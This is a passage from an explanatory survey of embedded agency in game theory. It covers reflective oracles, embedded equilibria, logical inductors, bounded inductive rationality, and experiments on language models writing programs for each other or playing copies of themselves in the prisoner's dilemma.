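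The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, so it helps to rescale them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a reward of 0 and 0.3 for a reward of 1 become 0.25 and 0.75. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the rescaled mixture learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops responding, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences.

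Wyeth proposed giving this design a reflective oracle, which puts the agent back inside its own hypothesis class. His "self-reflective AIXI" combines a joint mixture with Self-AIXI's one-step planning. He also found that, with a reflective oracle, using one joint mixture or two separate ones makes surprisingly little difference. Each version gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. An agent with separate mixtures can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is not.

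This comparison concerns whole histories, so two agents whose predictions agree in the long run can still disagree about what would follow from an action they almost never take. Such disagreements can determine whether they cooperate.

Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing actions in the same way. He has marked this theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't normally take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a different kind of reflective oracle might repair it.

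### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues developed the joint approach into a general theory of games. Their agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which assigns a probability to every history of actions and observations. A universe therefore describes the agent as well as its environment. In a two-player game with known rules, a universe is a pair of strategies, one for each player.

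The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation and each of its own actions. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one half to a universe in which both players always cooperate, and one half to a universe in which both always defect. If it cooperates, it rules out the second universe and becomes certain that its opponent cooperates too. If it instead gave a quarter to each of the four combinations of these strategies, it would learn nothing about its opponent from its own move.

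Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by dividing a universe's weight by the product of the weights of its two parts and taking the logarithm. In the first case each part has a weight of one half, so the ratio is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, which gives one bit. In the second case the ratio is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1, which gives zero bits. If every universe scores zero, an agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent that is separate from its environment.

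There are good reasons to expect a connection between an agent and its environment, which may contain other agents. Two AI agents may run on the same underlying model, or may have arrived at similar solutions to the same problem. A Solomonoff prior also gives more weight to shorter programs, which favours universes where agents share code, because the code has to appear only once. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior always connects the agent with its environment to some extent, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

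### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

These agents use evidential decision theory, so they evaluate each action using the probabilities they would have after learning that they had taken it. An agent using causal decision theory instead keeps the same beliefs about its opponent for every action it compares.

Consider one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The agent believes with probability p that its opponent is an exact copy that will make the same move. Otherwise the opponent is unrelated and cooperates with probability c. We assume that the agent's move doesn't reveal which kind of opponent it faces. An evidential agent then expects:

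- 2p + 2(1 − p)c from cooperating, because a copy would cooperate too
- 1 + 2(1 − p)c from defecting, because a copy would defect too

The difference is 2p − 1, so cooperation is better whenever p is above one half, no matter how often unrelated opponents cooperate. In the table, they are assumed to cooperate half the time.

| Probability that the opponent is a copy | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
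|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A causal agent defects in every row.

Agents can also learn that they are facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other's strategy being an independent draw from a long list. The agents break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, although neither knows this in advance. Each matching round raises the probability they assign to facing a copy, because a copy is certain to match and an unrelated opponent would match only by chance.

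Let m be the probability that a strategy from the list has defected in every round so far, given that its opponent did too. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is:

```
p = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)
```

Suppose that 5% of the weight on the list belongs to strategies that never stop defecting, and that half of the remaining strategies drop out in each round by cooperating. With α = 10%, the probability of a copy starts at 10% and rises to 17%, 28%, 40% and 50.4% over the first four rounds. Both agents defect in those rounds and cooperate from round 5 on. With α = 4%, the probability never rises above 45.5%, so they defect forever. In this example, the agents only ever cooperate if α is above about 4.8%.

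The same two programs can therefore cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on an untested prior belief. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large α, because describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares individual pairs, while α depends on the combined weight of all pairs of each kind. Pairs of different agents far outnumber pairs of copies, so their combined weight can still be large. The threshold also depends on how much weight the prior gives to "always defect", a very short program.

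### Whether one's own action is evidence

Causal decision theorists reject the step that leads to cooperation, because the copy's move doesn't depend causally on the agent's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. The dispute resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. Both sides agree that two evidential agents who recognise each other as copies get 2 each and that two causal agents get 1 each, but they disagree about whether this makes cooperation rational.

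Meulemans and colleagues accept causal reasoning for an agent that acts on a system from outside. But they argue that an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe it is predicting, so ignoring what the decision reveals would make its predictions worse.

This reply is most convincing for copies, because the same calculation produces both moves. Other correlations are less clear cases, such as the one between petting a kitten and having a parasite. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of similarity would register any connection between an agent and its environment, including those unrelated to similar reasoning.

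An agent with a model of universes can also cooperate without evidential reasoning about copies. If an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't know the rules of the game, it could give probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. It would then cooperate under the same condition as before, but because it believed that its cooperation caused the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, but the agent would never see evidence against it. The two kinds of agent then differ in their explanations and in how plausible their priors are.

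An embedded agent that trusts Newcomb's predictor takes one box, as other evidential agents do, but the version with transparent boxes remains unsolved.

As an agent learns to predict itself, it gives less and less probability to the actions it won't take, but it still has to work out what each of them would be evidence for. Wyeth poses as an open problem what would happen if such an agent read its own source code. With a reflective oracle, its mixture never gives a finite history a probability of exactly zero, so it can still work this out. But its answers about very unlikely actions may come from hypotheses it has almost ruled out.

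### Embedded equilibria

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed its strategy, the others would not change theirs. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption in two new definitions.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium:

- Each player's strategy is an evidential best response to that player's own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

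The definition must also cover players' beliefs about actions that never happen. If both players are certain to cooperate, calculating the probability that one defects given that the other defects requires dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore consider beliefs that give every action at least a small positive probability, and let the probabilities of the unlikely actions shrink towards zero.

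For example, suppose a player believes that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the player's own defection would be conclusive evidence that the opponent defects. The player therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the player believes it defects alone with probability ε. It then expects 3 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer a best response. Both sets of beliefs predict the same observed behaviour. More generally, if the player believes that the opponent defects with probability s when the player defects, it expects 3 − 2s from defecting, so cooperation requires s to be at least one half.

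In an embedded equilibrium, the players can't choose these beliefs separately. They share a probability distribution that describes how their strategies depend on each other, for example through common genes or because a designer gave them the same program. They use this distribution to work out what an otherwise impossible action would imply. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the shared distribution treats the strategies as independent. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

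Embedded equilibria also differ from correlated equilibria in that a player's own deviation can be evidence that others are deviating too. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow private signals from a common source, as drivers follow traffic lights, and a driver who runs a red light doesn't take this as evidence that other drivers are disobeying theirs.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that play converges if every agent plans optimally, gives positive probability to every finite history, and has beliefs that contain a grain of truth about the real universe, including its own policy. What it converges to depends on the setting:

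| Setting | What play eventually approximates |
|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same game, and all players start with the same mixture | Behaviour close to that of an embedded equilibrium |
| Unknown game with private observations | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which players may also rely on their private histories |

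The last result is weaker than it sounds, because Meulemans and colleagues also proved that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. These beliefs can be dogmatic, like those that keep ordinary Bayesian agents from exploring. Embedded agents may also be dogmatic in another way, believing that departing from their usual policy, although harmless in itself, would be evidence that they live in a universe with low rewards.

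Thompson sampling could help correct such beliefs, but it has not yet been adapted to embedded agents. Random exploration may lead an agent to disable itself.

### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence results assume a grain of truth, so they require a class of universes that includes the agents that reason about that class. Meulemans and colleagues construct two such classes. One extends earlier work on reflective oracles from environments to universes, and the other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

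The inductor is a mixture of all universes that certain machines can produce, weighted by a prior such as Solomonoff's. These machines can ask an oracle whether the mixture itself, after a given history, gives the next bit a probability above q of being 1. As with a reflective oracle, the answer must be correct unless that probability is exactly q, in which case it may be random.

Suppose a machine is designed to contradict the mixture's prediction. It checks whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The machine has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture, and the other machines together contribute 0.48 to the probability of 1.

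- If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would output 0 and the total would be 0.48, so the answer would be wrong.
- If it always answered no, the machine would output 1 and the total would be 0.58, which is also wrong.
- If it answers no a fifth of the time, the total is 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, and a random answer is allowed.

If the other machines contributed 0.6 instead, the oracle could answer yes. The machine would still do the opposite, but it would have too little weight to make the answer wrong.

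Every machine in the mixture may call the oracle, so the oracle's answers have to be consistent for all of them. The answers determine what the machines output, the outputs determine the mixture, and the answers have to agree with that mixture. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such a fixed point exists for every prior that gives each machine some weight and that a program can approximate from below. They don't know whether it is unique.

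The proof requires a limit on oracle calls. Before each output bit, a machine must calculate the maximum number of calls it will make, without consulting the oracle. If calls were unlimited, a machine could repeat one question until the oracle answers yes, then output 1. If the oracle answers yes with probability one in a billion, the machine is certain to output 1 eventually. If that probability is zero, it never outputs anything. A tiny change in the oracle's answer probabilities can therefore change the machine's output completely. Fixed-point arguments like Nash's need probabilities to change gradually, which the limit on calls ensures.

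A reflective oracle allows unlimited calls because it may treat a machine that never halts as if it had produced an output. The two devices therefore have different advantages:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What the oracle answers questions about | The output of any machine that uses it | The predictions of one mixture |
| Machines that never halt | The oracle may assign their missing probability to either output | Their missing probability doesn't count |
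| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Oracle calls per output | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a finite number of steps |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction than a reflective oracle is, because the oracle's arbitrary treatment of machines that never halt can affect predictions for reasons unrelated to simplicity. However, agents that use the inductor can only plan approximately. They still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

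Both constructions require all the agents to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency", because the oracle fixes the agents' beliefs about each other before they interact. They leave open how agents could reach roughly consistent predictions without a shared oracle. They also expect that any version that runs on a real computer would probably lack the grain of truth that their convergence results require, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

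## What agents with limited computation can do

Every real agent has to act after a finite number of steps, without a halting oracle or a reflective oracle. Some of the solutions still work under these constraints. Programs that randomly stop simulating are ordinary programs, and two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Duclaux and colleagues have also settled, with a computer-checked proof, a case that Critch and colleagues left open, in which a length-limited FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so in a proof system that treats the two words alike, either both programs find their proofs or neither does. If both did, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent would defect, which is impossible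 if the system proves only truths. So neither program finds a proof, and FairBot defects while the other program cooperates.

Reflective oracles are much harder to replace.

### Why convergence is not enough

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to their answers. This is of limited use because convergence alone doesn't tell us when a guess is final. For example, to guess whether a program halts, we can run it, say "no" while it runs, and change to "yes" if it stops. These guesses converge for every program and change at most once. But if the guess is still "no" after a billion steps, we can't tell whether it will change, and no program can calculate in general how long to wait.

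Two agents may also act on different answers if they stop searching at different stages. Suppose two players who both want to match pennies run the same search for a reflective oracle, one up to stage 20 and the other up to stage 25. If the search finds at stage 23 that an earlier choice was a dead end, it goes back and changes some answers, so one player may show heads and the other tails. They would agree eventually, but they have to move now, and neither knows whether the search has settled.

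The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy expects bounded replacements for reflective oracles to come in many versions, just as the oracles do. Agents using different versions might then have no guarantees about each other.

### Prices on mathematical statements

Another approach is to let an agent be uncertain about calculations it hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

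*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices of shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. Traders can buy and sell at these prices using any strategy that runs in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

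For example, suppose a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is 7 stayed near 20 cents for every n. A trader could sell one of these shares each day. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would make an average of 10 cents per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

Logical inductors also learn what programs do, often long before they could run them. If a fast program generates a list of other programs, all of which halt, then the price of "the nth program halts" is close to $1 by day n, however long the nth program takes to halt. If none of the listed programs halts, the inductor learns to assign a low probability to their halting within any computable time limit. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because the inductor never becomes certain that a program runs forever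 unless a proof exists.

### A statement about its own price

A statement can refer to the inductor's own prices. For each day n, let Sₙ be the statement "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents".

| Price on day n | Sₙ is | What a share pays | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | True | $1 | Buy, for a gain of 60 cents |
| 60 cents | False | Nothing | Sell, for a gain of 60 cents |

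A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 49 cents gains at least 51 cents per share, because Sₙ is true on those days. If there were infinitely many such days, the trader's profit would be unlimited, so the price can be below 49 cents only finitely often. It can also exceed 51 cents only finitely often, because otherwise a trader that sells above 51 cents would make unlimited profit. The argument works for any limits around 50 cents, however narrow, so the price converges to 50 cents.

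The rules require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so a trader cannot sell only at exactly 50 cents, where Sₙ is false and selling is profitable. It must also sell at prices very slightly below, where Sₙ is true and it loses money. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

A reflective oracle must answer a question of this kind at random, with probability exactly one half. A logical inductor assigns a probability close to one half without an oracle, but only after learning the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, may converge very slowly, and isn't designed to make decisions. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner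 needs for a particular task.

### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* why an agent can't choose actions by using a logical inductor's prices to calculate expected payoffs. The agent would need predictions about actions it won't take, the same difficulty that led to spurious proofs. They instead judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

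The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory has two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by an ever larger total.

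An agent might have to choose between a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and 0 if it chooses the gamble. An agent that could calculate everything would contradict itself. If it knew that it would take the 0.5, the gamble would be worth 1, so it would gamble instead, and if it knew that it would gamble, the gamble would be worth 0, so it would take the 0.5.

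The bounded agent avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the 0.5 and expect 0.5" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates are therefore eventually at least 0.5, and under the rule against overestimation, its average reward must be at least 0.5 too. Gambling always yields 0, so the agent must take the certain 0.5 nearly every time. The same reasoning leads it to take one box in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem.

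Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each one receives a small allowance every round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so even a bad one can eventually afford another test. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the tests barely reduce the agent's average reward.

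The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, no agent that runs within a given time limit can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run within the same limit. Like AIXI, the agent is more powerful than anything in its hypothesis class. This is less of a problem here than it is for AIXI, because the hypotheses only have to give good advice and don't have to describe the opponent.

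### What the theory implies for games

When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each eventually averages at least as much as it could guarantee by always making the same move. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a converse. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of agents that meets the standard will settle into play arbitrarily close to it.

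In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2, is possible. It could happen if both agents ran their tests in the same rounds, and did so less and less often. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3. Whenever one agent tests it, the other does too, so both defect and get 1. The promise fails every time, and both return to cooperating. They can't be doing this for fear of later punishment, because they care only about the current round. However, another pair that meets the same standard could defect almost always, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome the players reach.

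In matching pennies, the theory guarantees a player a payoff of only 0, because a player that always shows heads may lose every round. The theory therefore allows a pair of agents in which the matcher wins 90% of the time, although the mismatcher could win half the rounds by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately don't require agents to randomise.

### Models that leave part of the opponent's behaviour open

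Kosoy approaches the grain of truth problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of what an opponent does. Suppose the mismatcher is too complicated to simulate but always shows heads in every tenth round. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the other rounds, but an incomplete model can include only the rule about the tenth. Mathematically, the model is the set of all probability distributions that obey the rule.

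The agent gives more weight to models that are shorter programs, much as AIXI does. A model can then be correct about an opponent that no program in the class could reproduce.

Expected payoffs are no longer well defined, because different distributions in a set may give different values. Kosoy proposes minimising the greatest possible regret, where regret is the best strategy's payoff minus the agent's payoff. Suppose the matcher knows nothing about its opponent. If it shows heads and the opponent shows tails, its regret is 1, but if it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 0.5 whatever the opponent does. So, without predicting anything, it tosses a coin, which is also its equilibrium strategy.

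Kosoy considered maximising the worst possible payoff, but this can leave an agent with no reason to learn. If each of several slot machines might pay nothing from now on, they all look equally bad to the agent, even after one has paid out repeatedly.

Kosoy presented this as a research plan and hoped to prove later that such agents converge to equilibrium. The agent must also choose its whole strategy in advance, because the strategy with the least regret at the start may no longer have the least regret after an observation. The number of ways the game can unfold grows exponentially with its length, so the proposal doesn't yet give a practical algorithm.

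### Predicting a stronger agent

Researchers have pointed out that reflective oracles avoid a problem that bounded agents can't. A weak agent with an oracle can find out a strong agent's action probabilities directly, but without one it faces the same difficulty as AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, whose hypotheses are too small to run another AIXItl. A hypothesis about an equal or stronger agent would have to draw conclusions about a calculation much larger than itself.

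A weaker agent can sometimes easily predict the outcome of a stronger agent's actions. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Logical induction and incomplete models both use such regularities, and neither requires the weaker agent to run the stronger one.

They help much less when the stronger agent can calculate the weaker one's prediction and wants to defy it. Suppose the matcher is a logical inductor that shows heads if its price for "the mismatcher shows heads today" is at least 50 cents. The mismatcher has enough time to calculate this price and shows heads only if it is below 50 cents. This makes the statement equivalent to one about its own price, like Sₙ, so the price converges to 50 cents and no efficient trader can profit from it. Yet the matcher loses every round. It would win half the rounds if it tossed a coin that the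 mismatcher couldn't predict.

### Language models that write programs for each other

Until recently, people had to write the programs for program games themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could write them. To check first whether the models understood such programs, they had each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this task is easier than mutual prediction because the opponent is fixed and never reads the strategy's code.

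In the main experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play each other. Every program could read its opponent's code while it ran. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds. After every match, each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new one. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three goals: maximising payoff, doing so without deception, and doing so with deception where useful.

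The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted, but mainly by rewriting their programs between matches. A second model, used as a judge, classified only about 10% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

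One program came closer to simulating its opponent. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, it listed its possible moves, worked out how a greedy opponent would reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. It looked only one step ahead and assumed the opponent followed a simple rule instead of running the opponent's code, so there was no risk of an endless loop. The experiment shows that language models can write programs that react to other programs, but it doesn't test what happens when two programs simulate each other.

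Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player splits a sum of money or keeps it all. Glass did this partly because of the results of earlier tournaments. In one from 2013, programs could read each other's source code, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

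One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent, as with the two copiers in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the tournament, chose sharing, and Mirror finished first. Two other models rejudged all 81 pairings and agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them, including Mirror against itself. Glass attributes the cooperative result to the judge, not the strategy. The judge selected one of two consistent answers, much as a shared oracle would, rather than solving the loop by simulation.

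### Language models that play copies of themselves

Language models resemble the agents that predict their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) notes that such a model predicts both its own actions and its observations. Two copies of a model might therefore coordinate without reading any code, if each predicts the other's action from what it would do itself.

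*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in about 53,000 one-round games without communication, telling each model only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 meant the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four of the seven, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma.

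The eleven smaller models often did well when both copies had to make the same choice. When the copies had to choose differently, several scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible score. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps copies match but gives them no way to take different roles. Copies can match without simulating each other, because two copies with the same habits will often pick the same option.

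Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't always help agents coordinate. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents coordinated worse when told that the same model was playing both roles.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after they were told how similar they were to the other player. The stated similarity ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, with ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

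Some of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and then calculated expected payoffs, as an evidential agent would. But Kundu and colleagues supplied the scores, so the experiment tests how models use a prediction, not whether they can predict a copy. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores based on random noise.

There is some evidence that AI models can't predict their own behaviour especially well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models say about their own behaviour with what they do. A model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour barely better than other models' behaviour, and larger models were not clearly better. A model that tries to predict its copy by asking itself what it would do may be relying mostly on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

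Reasoning about other agents can also loop without any simulation. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of agents repeatedly guessed too high, overcorrected and guessed too low, because they didn't divide the task between them. Another model, Qwen3, kept looping in its written reasoning. It was repeating its own text and never ran another agent, unlike the penny programs in their endless loop.
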